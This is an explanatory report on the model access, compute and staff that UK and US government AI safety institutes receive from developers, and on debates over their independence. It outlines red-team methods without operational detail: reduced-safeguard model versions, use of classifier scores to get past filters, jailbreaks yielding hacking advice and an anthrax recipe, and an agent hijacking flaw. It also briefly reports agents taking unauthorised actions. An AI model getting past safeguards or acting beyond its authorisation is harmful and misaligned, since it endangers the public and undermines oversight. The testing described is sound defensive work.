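# Model access, compute and staff that government AI safety institutes received from developers and partners

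## What the institutes are and what they receive outside their budgets

AI safety institutes are government bodies that test advanced AI models and research the harm those models could do, so that officials do not have to rely on the developers' own claims. The best known are the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Most of the models they test come from frontier developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which build the most capable general AI systems.

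Taxpayers fund both institutes, but a good part of the resources they use comes from outside their budgets. Developers let them test models before public release. Companies and other public bodies supply computing power, outside organisations lend staff, and many of the institutes' own specialists turned down far higher pay to work there. These are in-kind resources, meaning access, equipment, services or people's time provided instead of money. They let an institute do more than its budget would allow, but they also make it reliant on providers who could withdraw them.

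### How the institutes arose

The British institute grew out of the Foundation Model Taskforce, named after the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. Rishi Sunak's government announced £100 million for the taskforce in April 2023 and made Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, its chair in June. That spring Sunak also met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in Downing Street. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times report carried by The Star, dates the institute's origin to that meeting. Sunak recalled them telling him that AI's abilities were accelerating, with consequences for jobs, government and national security. The heads of companies that the institute would later test therefore helped persuade the prime minister that the problem was urgent, though this does not show that they designed the government's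 response.

In November 2023 Sunak hosted a summit of world leaders on AI safety at Bletchley Park, where he announced that the taskforce would become a permanent AI Safety Institute. The US government announced its own AI Safety Institute the same week. The Commerce Department placed it inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards.

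Australia, Canada, China, France, India, Japan and Singapore have since formed similar institutes. Australia did so in 2026, after Jade Leung of the British institute went there to meet government leaders. In November 2024 officials from nine countries and the European Union met in San Francisco to launch an international network of such institutes, which did not include China or India. The members differ considerably in size and purpose, and only some test unreleased models.

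Both of the original institutes have since changed their names. On 14 February 2025 the UK government replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its institute's name. Ten days later Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, explained the change in a written statement, which a minister repeated in the House of Lords (UK Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). Kyle tied the institute's work to national security and to protecting citizens from crime. The fuller text on Parallel Parliament (2025), a site that republishes parliamentary proceedings, lists the new partners as the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory, the National Cyber Security Centre, and the Home Office, which would share a new team on criminal misuse. In June 2025 the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the US institute CAISI, also dropping "Safety".

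### What they do, and what they cannot do

AISI tests leading models before and after release, researches safeguards, and briefs ministers and allied governments. Its "red team" attacks models as a malicious user might and reports what it finds to the developer. In the weeks before May 2026, the team got through the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours and drew hacking advice out of it. AISI says its staff have found major gaps in every leading model they have tested. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, described the purpose of this work in the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* as working with developers to find vulnerabilities "and fix them before they are widely used".

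CAISI has a narrower brief. It measures what commercial models can do, mostly where national security is at stake, and is the industry's main point of contact in the federal government. When it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026, its staff had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of models that nobody outside the developers and the government had seen, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Evaluators from other agencies can take part, and some give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, which CAISI convenes.

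AISI and CAISI are not regulators, and they cannot make a developer hand over a model, delay a launch or repair a flaw that their staff have found. NIST describes the product improvements that follow CAISI's testing as "voluntary". The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) quotes Narayan's appeal to developers in October 2026: "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system". Narayan promised to legislate "wherever necessary", but AISI had no power to order a developer to withhold a system.

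The institutes get model access through voluntary memoranda that no law requires developers to sign or renew. The terms vary between memoranda.

### Where AISI sits, and how big the two are

For most of its existence AISI was a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). On 22 July 2026 the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, abolished DSIT and divided its functions among other ministries. Responsibility for AISI went to the Cabinet Office, which coordinates government for the prime minister (Cabinet Office, *Machinery of Government changes*, 2026). Two days later the UK government's *AI to power change at the heart of government* gave AISI's location more exactly as the Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet, a new unit that joins Downing Street to the core of the Cabinet Office. AISI's web page still named DSIT after the move.

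The AI Security Institute (AISI) says it receives £66 million per financial year and has more than 100 technical staff. The June 2025 spending review set aside £240 million for it (Civil Service World, *Spending Review*), and the Chancellor added £120 million in October 2026 (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). CAISI was to receive about $10 million in 2026, roughly a ninth of AISI's annual funding.

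### Four kinds of help that a budget misses

**Pre-release access** is permission to test a model before its developer releases it. Often the developer also supplies a reduced-safeguard version, a copy with its refusals or filters weakened or removed. Testers need this version because a model that refuses questions about anthrax may still be able to answer them in detail, and an ordinary copy would show only the refusal. Developers don't bill for this access or sell unreleased models with the safety features removed, so there is no invoice or market price to value it by.

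The degree of access also varies, so a count of models tested, or a statement that an institute "had access", is hard to interpret. AISI advertises "privileged access" to developers' approaches to building their models, but The New York Times reported that AISI's researchers do not receive information about how top models are trained and created. Both could be accurate if developers describe their methods in general terms but withhold the details.

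**Compute** means the computing power used for testing and research. Companies can donate it as compute credits, which are prepaid use of their cloud computers or models, free or at a discount. Because credits have a price, they are the one company gift that could be valued in pounds. The government has done this for the AI Biosecurity Lab, a non-profit separate from AISI that it launched in October 2026 with £100 million of public money. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) itemises up to £200 million more in company commitments. OpenAI promised £100 million in compute and model credits, together with access to its most capable relevant models. Anthropic promised up to £100 million in model credits, model access and technical support. The total is hard to interpret because a credit's face value reflects what the seller charges, which can be well above what it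 costs the seller to run the model, and Anthropic's figure also includes access and staff time that have no obvious price.

Some outside compute comes from the government. AISI has priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of public computing through the UK's AI Research Resource and exascale supercomputer programme. That sum is the cost of the whole programme, which other researchers also use, rather than AISI's share. The government records the money under another heading, so it doesn't appear in AISI's budget.

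**Secondments** are temporary postings in which a person works for one body while still employed by another. The salary appears in the host's budget as ordinary spending if the host reimburses the home employer, but not if the home employer keeps paying it. The lender may be a company, a university or another part of government. Which one it is matters a good deal for the host's independence, because a secondee from a developer expects to return there.

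Some specialists work at the institutes for less than the market pays, and the budget records their salary but not the pay they give up. Below the most senior posts, AISI's staff can earn up to £145,000 a year, and many gave up multimillion packages at AI companies for what some of them call a "tour of duty". If an engineer turns down £1 million a year at a frontier developer for a post at £145,000, the accounts show £145,000, and the engineer in effect gives the institute the other £855,000 each year.

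Joining an institute can also mean giving up wealth. Hogarth, who moved from the taskforce to become the institute's chair, was an early investor in Anthropic. He sold his stake after joining to avoid a conflict of interest, a choice he called "expensive". Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023, and by May 2026 its value looked set to reach $900 billion.

The pay that staff give up to work at an institute differs from the other contributions because it comes from individuals. A developer can end pre-release access or stop issuing credits, but it cannot withdraw the goodwill of an employee who has already left. It can, however, make its next job offer larger.

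### Four tests of independence

Whether this reliance does harm depends on how it affects an institute's independence. Independence includes several freedoms, and an institute can lose one while keeping the others.

An institute's freedom to choose what to test depends heavily on the type of model. Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone may download and examine them. The AI Security Institute has compared the hacking abilities of two such open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with those of closed models, and it needed no permission to test the open ones. Testers can use a closed model as a customer would once it is released, but before then they can test only what the developer offers.

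The freedom to reach findings comes next. It means that testers can choose their methods, run them for long enough and draw conclusions that the developer has not edited. A developer can weaken this freedom without pressuring the testers, by delivering a model a few days before launch or by supplying only the version with its safeguards on. The testers' report would then be honest but based on too little evidence.

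The freedom to publish is harder to judge from outside, because reports can go unpublished for good reasons. AISI keeps much of its research private and shares it only with certain government agencies and companies. Some of this secrecy is clearly sensible, since a full account of how its red team extracted an anthrax recipe would help others do the same. The New York Times also agreed not to name the chatbot in that demonstration. An institute is less independent if a developer can stop publication for the developer's own reasons, but an outsider who sees only that a report never appeared cannot tell whether that happened.

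Last, an institute needs to get the next model even when its findings on the last one embarrassed the developer. This test is the most demanding, because a developer that dislikes a report can delay the next invitation without disputing the findings. AISI's record was good up to the spring of 2026. After years of finding faults in models from Anthropic and other developers, it was the only government organisation outside the US to receive Anthropic's Mythos for testing that April. Later in the year, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. A refusal fails the test only if the findings caused it, and a developer may have other reasons, including its own government's wishes.

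### Dependence on companies and dependence on governments

That possibility points to a second kind of reliance, which people often confuse with the first. An institute depends on companies for access, credits and some secondees, but on governments for its money, its public computing, its place in Whitehall or Washington and, ultimately, its existence. If a company gains too much influence, the risk is capture, meaning that a public body comes to serve the interests of the firms it is meant to scrutinise. An institute under too much government influence may be quite tough on companies and still test only what ministers want tested.

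Ministers do use that influence. Kyle told Parliament, in UK Parliament's *Letter AI Security Institute*, that he had "instructed the Institute" to take a leading role in testing models, open or closed, wherever they came from, which widened AISI's field. The AI Now Institute, a research group often critical of the technology industry, objected in its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (2025) that the partnership with the Ministry of Defence's laboratory signalled a turn towards using frontier AI in defence and national security. In the US, CAISI and the developers renegotiated their earlier agreements to reflect the commerce secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan, so a change in political priorities affected the terms of access.

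AISI now sits in the Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet, alongside the AI Taskforce, whose job is to drive growth from AI and spread its use through public services. Leung has been both vice-chair of AISI and security adviser to the taskforce since autumn 2026, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). AISI can warn the prime minister quickly from this position, but its testers are now in the same office as people who need AI companies to invest in Britain.

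AISI also depends on the US government, because most of the developers whose models it wants are American. When AISI began evaluating the newest generation of models in October 2026, the Cabinet Office said this followed work with leading developers and the US government. Even with a willing developer, ministerial support and a full budget, AISI may still have to wait for the US government. CAISI does not depend on a foreign government in this way.

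## Four views of reliance on developers

Hardly anyone who follows AISI and CAISI disputes that they rely on AI companies, but people disagree about whether the reliance was worthwhile and who could end it. The debate has taken place mostly in Britain, and it intensified in September 2026 after Anthropic withheld a model from AISI. It has produced four overlapping positions, and some ministers and analysts hold two at once.

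### Partnership

British ministers describe AISI's arrangement with developers as a success that depended on trust. In March 2026 Narayan, the AI minister, told MPs that "close collaboration with industry" let the two sides share information. Narayan added that, before releasing their models, developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic had fixed many of the vulnerabilities AISI found, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A minister quoted by Westminster Brief called AISI "one of the only labs in the world" to have engaged with every frontier company before deployment. CAISI's work fits this view, since it also tests models under voluntary agreements with developers.

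The case starts from the fact that money can't buy an unreleased model. The Cabinet Office boasted in September, as AJ Bell reported, of the "best-funded, best-resourced security institute globally", but even a well-funded government has to ask the developer for such a model or compel the developer to hand it over. Compulsion would probably produce little more than the law specified, such as a model delivered on the last permitted day with nobody from the developer on hand to explain how its filters work. Developers who trust the testers have a reason to offer more, because they would rather hear about a fault in private than read about it after launch.

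Developers may more readily trust a body that cannot punish them. The EU's AI Office has legal power to evaluate general-purpose models, but developers are reluctant to give it access because it is a regulator, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by the London defence think tank RUSI. This is the best support for the view, but it is only suggestive because RUSI does not measure the reluctance.

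Defenders of partnership make a similar argument about staff. Geoffrey Irving led research teams at OpenAI and DeepMind before becoming AISI's chief scientist in 2024. Irving gave two main reasons for the move in *Why I joined AISI*. Progress on safety was too slow for the pace of AI, so governments needed to know the risks, and technical work close to policy had an even greater shortage of senior researchers than safety work inside the companies. All but one of the many people Irving consulted thought AISI was the better choice. The job also offered unusual freedom. When Irving asked what there was to work on besides evaluations, someone replied "What do you think?", and Irving filled a whiteboard with topics.

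Salary is not among those reasons. If other specialists think as Irving does, a government could not have hired them simply by paying more, and a conventional enforcement agency with fixed duties might have struggled to hire them at all. But Irving's essay is one person's account, and it ends with an invitation to apply for jobs. Irving has since left. By October 2026 a parliamentary witness list, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026), listed Irving as co-founder and chief scientist of an organisation called Resolution.

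Ministers also respond to the complaint that AISI lacks powers by saying that they designed it that way. In July 2025 Feryal Clark, then a technology minister, was asked about statutory powers and said that regulators should govern most AI systems at the point of use, according to UK Parliament records. Under this arrangement, a hospital regulator deals with AI in hospitals and a financial regulator with AI in banks, while AISI supplies evidence to the government. The arrangement has cross-party support. In the Lords in June 2026, Mark Harper, a former Conservative minister, cited AISI as something Britain was doing well and opposed creating a single AI regulator, according to Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 4th June 2026* (2026).

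The partnership view does not rule out legislation altogether. The government once promised to put AISI on a statutory footing, but with the aim of strengthening its voluntary work with developers, as SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* noted. What ministers have resisted is compulsion. In December 2026 the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected mandatory independent testing on the ground that a British law passed alone could restrict access to technology developed overseas, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026). The prime minister had taken a softer line a week earlier. Burnham asked companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). The partnership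 case needs five things to be true:

1. Nobody sells unreleased models or copies with weakened safeguards, so a larger budget would not have bought them.
2. Developers give more, and give it earlier, to testers who cannot punish them.
3. Specialists will accept lower pay for influence and freedom in their work, and fewer would accept it at an enforcement agency.
4. Cooperation makes models safer, because developers fix the faults that testers report.
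5. A British law compelling access would cost more cooperation than it secured.

### Dependence

Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, took the opposite view and wanted governments to make independent safety testing mandatory. Newton-Rex wrote on X in September 2026 that an institute that relies on companies volunteering their models "has no teeth", as reported in The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

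Part of the complaint is that developers decide what gets tested. This is like letting restaurants turn away hygiene inspectors. An inspector could report honestly on every kitchen she entered, but diners would learn nothing about the rest, and restaurants with something to hide would be the most likely to refuse.

The other part concerns what happens after a test, when AISI can advise developers but not compel them. Ritchie raised this in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* against people who say that Britain needs no further protection because AISI already provides it. Even if every AISI report is accurate, a respected tester can make binding rules look unnecessary, which suits developers who would prefer to avoid them.

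A more serious charge is that dependence changes what testers report. Newton-Rex's remark does not establish this, since a tester without powers can still be blunt. The argument for it is that the same testers and developers deal with each other again over every new model. Suppose AISI's staff find an embarrassing fault a week before a launch. If they publish it in full, they may wait longer for access to the next model, whereas almost nobody outside will know if they tone it down. The developer need not threaten anyone, because the staff can work this out. They might leave an awkward test out of the plan, move a paragraph into a private annex or agree to a later publication date. Each choice could be defensible, but together they would give the public a milder picture than the testers have.

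Critics who argue this way would struggle to prove it, because influence of this kind would leave little trace. A lack of evidence therefore does not show that the influence is absent, but the charge is also hard to refute even if it is false. Testers also have an incentive to be strict, since one known to go easy on companies would soon be useless to ministers, and its approval would be worth little to the companies themselves. The Next Web described AISI as one of the most direct critics of how frontier agents behave, after AISI's testers caught OpenAI and Anthropic agents taking unauthorised actions in the lab that August.

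Four premises carry the dependence argument, and the first two could hold even if the third is false:

6. The developer decides whether testing happens, when it happens and on which version of the model.
7. An institute cannot make a developer act on what its staff find.
8. Testers who will need the next model have a reason to soften, delay or avoid unwelcome findings, even if nobody asks them to.
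9. Voluntary testing reassures the public and lawmakers more than it should, and so delays binding rules.

### Public power

In *Guardrails for growth* (November 2026), MPs on the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee accepted much of both arguments. They called AISI "an internationally recognised centre of expertise", credited its "invaluable work" to voluntary cooperation and access to talent, and wanted the government to protect and strengthen both. They also warned that Britain could not manage the risks of AI unless the government assembled people with the right skills. But they said that a voluntary system cannot ensure that officials see new models before launch, that companies report incidents, or that anyone acts if government testers and the developer disagree about whether a model is safe.

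The last of these matters most to the argument. If AISI's testers concluded that a model would give real help to someone making a biological weapon, and the developer's own testers concluded that it would not, the developer's judgement would currently prevail, because the developer decides when to launch. This would be true even if AISI were entirely independent, well funded and right. The committee's case therefore does not depend on whether companies have distorted AISI's findings.

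The MPs wrote that the government, accountable to Parliament, must ultimately decide which risks society accepts. They reasoned that testers may be able to estimate how much a model raises a novice's chances of producing a dangerous pathogen, but testing cannot establish how large an increase the public should tolerate in return for the model's benefits. Developers have a commercial interest in where that limit is set, and AISI's scientists have no mandate to set it.

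Supporters of public power disagree about whether a law should give the power to decide to ministers, a new regulator or AISI. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* suggested that Britain might eventually need a new regulator for frontier AI safety, and raised the possibility of interim powers for ministers. The campaign group ControlAI proposes making AISI an independent regulator with authority to enforce safety standards. AISI already has the expertise, so no one would need to build a second technical staff.

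The case for keeping the testers separate from the regulator is that the two jobs call for different relationships with developers. Engineers who think a conversation may end in a fine or a blocked launch will bring lawyers to it. If AISI only tests, its staff can keep talking frankly with developers while other officials hold the power to act. RUSI's observation about developers' reluctance towards the EU's AI Office supports this arrangement as much as the partnership view. However, a developer that knows AISI passes its results to a regulator may be just as guarded with AISI as with the regulator.

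Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights reached similar conclusions in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), which dealt mostly with discrimination, privacy and people's ability to get redress. The committee found that many regulators handle some of the harms of AI but no single body co-ordinates them, and that the law does not target the companies that create and shape the systems. It wanted responsibility to sit with whoever is best able to prevent the harm.

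The government has not closed the door on this view. Narayan (2026) wrote to Liam Byrne, the business committee's chair, in September that ministers were keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". Anyone who wants AISI's expertise backed by legal force has to defend these four claims:

10. The institutes' expertise is real, and a government that lost it would struggle to rebuild it.
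11. Goodwill cannot guarantee access, disclosure of incidents, or action when testers and developers disagree.
12. How much risk to accept is a political question, so people answerable to Parliament should settle it.
13. Parliament can compel access without driving away the specialists or making developers less open with them.

Premise 13 almost directly contradicts premise 5. The committee wanted both compulsion and continued cooperation, while Reynolds objected on the assumption that Britain would have to give up some of one to get the other.

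### Washington's control

Some analysts think relations between the British and US governments matter more than those between institute and company. Keegan McBride, director of science, technology and AI policy at the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, wrote on LinkedIn that the news that Anthropic had withheld a model was "just the start of what is to come", and that any British AI strategy that relied on AISI beyond the next two years "is unserious". According to The Next Web's account of McBride's reasoning, the US government increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. Britain has built a network of safety institutes that depend on early access to American models, which can look from Washington like an attempt to govern American technology from abroad.

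If McBride is right, AISI could do everything well and still lose access, because keeping developers' secrets and pleasing them with its findings would not change the interests of the US government. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reported the White House's reason for wanting American agencies to review new OpenAI and Anthropic models before AISI tested them: "Because they're American companies". AISI could not have met that objection by testing more carefully, because it concerns where the developers are based.

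The US government can also compel developers. In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two of its models for every foreign national, including the company's own foreign staff. Anthropic cut off access for all its customers to be sure of complying. RUSI concluded that allied users can lose a frontier model overnight if Washington wishes. It also argued that developers can win favour and contracts with the US security establishment by offering early access, so a company may put Washington first without being ordered to. On this account, capture can also mean that a government shapes what companies offer everyone else.

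American critics add that Britain brings this treatment on itself. The lawyer Preston Byrne suggested that Britain might see American software sooner if it were not "the global leader in censorship", a reference to its regulation of online speech. If such disputes can affect AISI's access, that access depends even less on how its testers behave.

The harm would extend beyond Britain. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, called withholding the model a "worrying precedent" and pointed out that AISI has more overall capacity than CAISI. If American review replaces British testing instead of preceding it, the job passes to the institute with less capacity.

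Supporters of this view draw different lessons from it. Dacombe's *Britain can't ban its way to AI power* (2026) described AISI's past access as "a system of patronage" that depended on the goodwill of American companies and, officials suspected, of the US government. Dacombe thought Britain should make more of its soft power. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) described Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 as a chance to agree global guardrails, but only with the US and China on board. RUSI wanted industry-wide access standards, which would make it easier for each developer to resist government pressure.

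Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, argue that AISI should depend less on early access. They credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities through pre-release testing and with drawing technical talent into government. But they think it can no longer take privileged access for granted, and they want it to build on work that needs no developer's permission. For instance, AISI could use Inspect, its open-source software for running evaluations, to help British firms that check AI systems become trusted suppliers. It could also research ways to verify what AI developers are doing and to trace the actions of AI agents. They warn against stretching its technical staff too thin, which implies that the new work would compete with testing for the same people.

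AISI did test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release in the same month that Anthropic withheld its model, and The Next Web noted that one refusal may be a single decision instead of a policy. The argument that Washington holds the decisive power does not require access to stop for good, only that the US government could stop it:

14. AISI mostly needs models from American companies, over which the US government has far more power than Britain's has.
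15. The US government can delay or cut off foreign testers even when the developer is willing.
16. It has lasting reasons to do so, because it treats its lead in AI as a security asset.
17. Neither a British law nor better relations with developers would remove that power.

British ministers use part of this argument when they oppose compulsory testing. Reynolds objected that frontier development is concentrated in the US and China, which limits what a British law could achieve. This is hard to reconcile with the partnership view, because if foreign governments control the supply, trust between AISI and developers cannot secure it either.

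### The questions in dispute

**How much capacity did the reliance add?** The case for partnership depends on developers' help having added a great deal. The value of early access is the difference between what AISI's staff learned from unreleased models and what they could have learned from open models, or from closed ones on the day customers got them. For staff, the comparison is with the people whom higher civil service pay could have attracted. A large gain would also be consistent with the critics' view, because the more capacity the developers' help added, the more an institute would lose if that help were withdrawn.

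Newton-Rex argues that developers can withdraw help from the institutes, while McBride argues that Washington can. Cases in which a developer was willing to help and the US government was not, or the reverse, would distinguish the two views. Most real cases are harder to interpret, because a company that withholds help at the White House's request may be obeying or may have wanted an excuse. The length of an interruption also matters. A delay of days shortens testers' time with a model before launch, while a permanent refusal leaves them without access until customers have it.

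**Did dependence influence what the institutes tested and published?** Premise 8 depends on the answer, but the business committee's argument would hold either way. Evidence of influence would include developers editing or delaying reports, testers avoiding certain subjects, or institutes losing access because of harsh findings. Evidence against it would be unwelcome findings that the institutes published and developers tolerated.

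**Would a law help?** Premises 5, 13 and 17 make incompatible predictions: that compulsion would damage cooperation, that it could preserve cooperation, and that Washington would make it irrelevant. The effect of a law depends largely on how far the developers' current help exceeds anything a statute could specify, and on how much they value British customers. Parliament cannot direct a company's work in California, but it can set conditions on selling a model in Britain, as the EU does for its own market. A developer could refuse the conditions and stay out of Britain, in which case AISI would still not have the model.

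## What pre-release access let the institutes do

Pre-release access could let testers learn about a model sooner, learn more about it, or find faults while the developer still has time to fix them. The quality of the evidence for these benefits varies considerably. The easiest way to judge it is to follow an access arrangement from the agreement to the fix, then compare the results with those of tests that needed no permission.

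### The agreement

In August 2024 the US institute signed separate memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, each set the framework for the institute to receive the company's major new models before and after public release. The institute and the companies would also research how to measure capabilities and reduce risks. The institute planned to work closely with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to the companies.

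CAISI later renegotiated these agreements to suit the Trump administration's priorities, MeriTalk reported. When Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed in May 2026, NIST said the agreements also supported testing in classified environments. In those environments, officials with secret knowledge of weapons or foreign hacking groups can test a model against what they know, which most company staff cannot do.

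The British government published the full text of one arrangement, DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025). Google DeepMind agreed to give AISI "priority technical access" to its frontier models and to exchange technical information, including signs that AI progress is accelerating. The memorandum runs for 36 months, is not legally binding and creates no financial commitments. Outside security, the company agreed to explore a "Gemini for Government" offer for departments and to try to develop a version of Gemini, its main AI model, based on England's national curriculum.

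A company might give testers access to win business from the government that employs them. To address this, the two sides stated in the memorandum that it would neither help nor hurt Google in competing for public contracts. That statement has no more legal force than the rest of the document, but ordinary procurement law still applies.

Google DeepMind had been testing its most capable models with AISI since November 2023, according to Isaac and Larter (2025) in *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute*, so the memorandum mostly put an existing practice in writing. On the same day, the company and AISI announced a separate research memorandum, under which they would share models, data and ideas and publish together. The research subjects included ways to monitor a model's written reasoning and AI's effects on users' wellbeing and the economy. AISI described the sharing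 as two-way in *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind*.

Microsoft signed with both institutes in May 2026. According to its *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation*, Microsoft staff would work with CAISI to develop methods for adversarial testing, including shared datasets and workflows. They would work with AISI to research how to evaluate dangerous capabilities and the safeguards against them, and how chatbots interact with people in sensitive situations.

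None of these published terms specifies a number of days, a model version or a list of models. "Priority technical access" could mean a month with a copy of a model without safeguards or an afternoon with roughly the access a customer has. The terms alone don't establish what access testers got, which depended on what the developers supplied.

### The model and the information that came with it

Developers protect commercial chatbots in several ways. They train the model to refuse harmful requests, run separate programs called classifiers that scan conversations and block dangerous ones, and ban users who keep trying. Testers want to know how much harm the model could do if all these protections failed and how hard it is to make them fail. They cannot measure both well with a single version of the model.

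Anthropic gave US CAISI and UK AISI a range of model versions, from completely unprotected to fully safeguarded, according to its *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). The unprotected versions showed testers what the model could do. They also gave testers a standard for judging whatever they later extracted from a protected version, since an answer that looks alarming may be useless in practice. NIST says that developers "frequently" supply CAISI with reduced-safeguard versions, which implies that they do not always do so.

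The companies also shared things that no customer sees. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) lists what AISI received for its work on biological misuse, besides reduced-safeguard versions:

- prototypes of safeguards that OpenAI had not yet released
- OpenAI's internal guidance on what counts as biological misuse
- the written reasoning of the models that monitor conversations for such misuse
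- the option of having some protections switched off, so that testers could examine one part of the system at a time

OpenAI stopped its systems from banning AISI's accounts. Anthropic supplied documents on the design of its safeguards, a record of known weaknesses, and detailed rules on which requests it prohibits. It also let testers see its classifiers' scores during testing. The scores helped testers tell whether each new attempt came closer to getting through, which is hard to tell from a blocked request alone.

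AISI said in *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* that its evaluations had benefited from "non-public tooling and safeguard details".

The extra help also makes the results harder to interpret. As OpenAI pointed out, real attackers would have none of these advantages and would find it much harder to discover some of the failures that AISI found. A list of flaws found this way therefore overstates how exposed the public was. The list is still useful, because details of a safeguard can leak and determined attackers have more time than AISI's staff.

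Anthropic and OpenAI were unusually open about their safeguards, but apparently less open about the models themselves. Neither listed the models' internal workings among the things it had shared with the institutes. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) classifies access by how far testers can see inside a model. Testers with black-box access can only send requests and read the replies, while those with white-box access can examine the model's internal workings and retrain it. Grey-box access lies in between. Outside evaluators often get only black-box access.

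Developers have some good reasons to limit access. Charnock and colleagues note that a tester who can retrain a model and study its classifiers would learn a great deal about how to get round them. Testers who work with several companies might also unintentionally pass know-how from one to another, and setting up secure access takes company staff time. Charnock and colleagues think that precautions common in other industries, such as temporary accounts and a single liaison officer, could probably deal with most of these problems.

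### The time allowed

Charnock and colleagues found that outside evaluators typically get access to a model for days rather than weeks. AISI and Apollo Research, a non-profit evaluator, each had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Longer access lets testers design methods for the particular model, repeat tests, and work out whether a failure came from the model or from their own software. The most likely mistake in a short test is missing a dangerous ability, because a model can fail a task for many reasons unrelated to its abilities.

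An institute could have months to test safeguards even when it had only a few days with a new model. AISI began testing OpenAI's protections against biological misuse in May 2025 and continued through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. The two teams met roughly once a week. Anthropic said it had daily contact with the institutes during critical phases. The longer access to safeguards makes sense if developers reuse much of the same safeguard system from one model to the next, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5.

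In June 2026 President Trump tried to make pre-release access longer and more regular for the most dangerous models. His executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework. Developers could use it to give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. An earlier, unsigned draft allowed 90 days, according to IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity*. The signed order rules out any mandatory licence or clearance before release.

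CAISI has no leading role in this route. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency lead the work, and the director of NIST, CAISI's parent body, is one of several officials they must consult. The NSA's director decides which models qualify, using a classified test of hacking ability. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Iris Liu objected that one official would both set the standard and judge models against it, and that no outsider could catch mistakes. Liu proposed that federally funded research centres check the assessments.

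The agencies finished the framework by its August deadline, but the White House would not disclose what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would use it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). The framework was still unpublished on 10 September (CBS News, 2026, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*), so it is hard to tell whether 30 days became the norm or stayed a rarely used maximum.

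### The report and the repair

In the OpenAI work, AISI's staff attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and the testing began again. AISI sent more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses, and OpenAI responded by changing its software, correcting how it enforced its rules, and retraining some of its classifiers. It also closed gaps in the product's configuration that could let harmful material through undetected. AISI judged that the safeguards had become substantially stronger. By the end, its staff needed sophisticated techniques to defeat the whole system, and they set off so many alerts that OpenAI would probably have caught and banned an ordinary attacker.

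Anthropic similarly reported that both institutes tested several versions of its classifiers on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before release, and found weaknesses before and after release. Anthropic patched some of them individually. One was serious enough that its engineers redesigned the structure of the safeguards, because a patch would have stopped a single attack without fixing the underlying weakness. Findings that lead to a redesign are probably the most valuable, since the new structure also protects later models.

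CAISI's best-known success involved ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for the user. CAISI staff used early access to learn how the system was built. After the release, they attacked it and found two security flaws that could have let a skilled attacker take control of the agent's computer and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. Their demonstration attack worked about half the time. CAISI reported the problem immediately, and OpenAI fixed it within one business day. Early access may well have sped up the discovery, but the public was already using the product by then.

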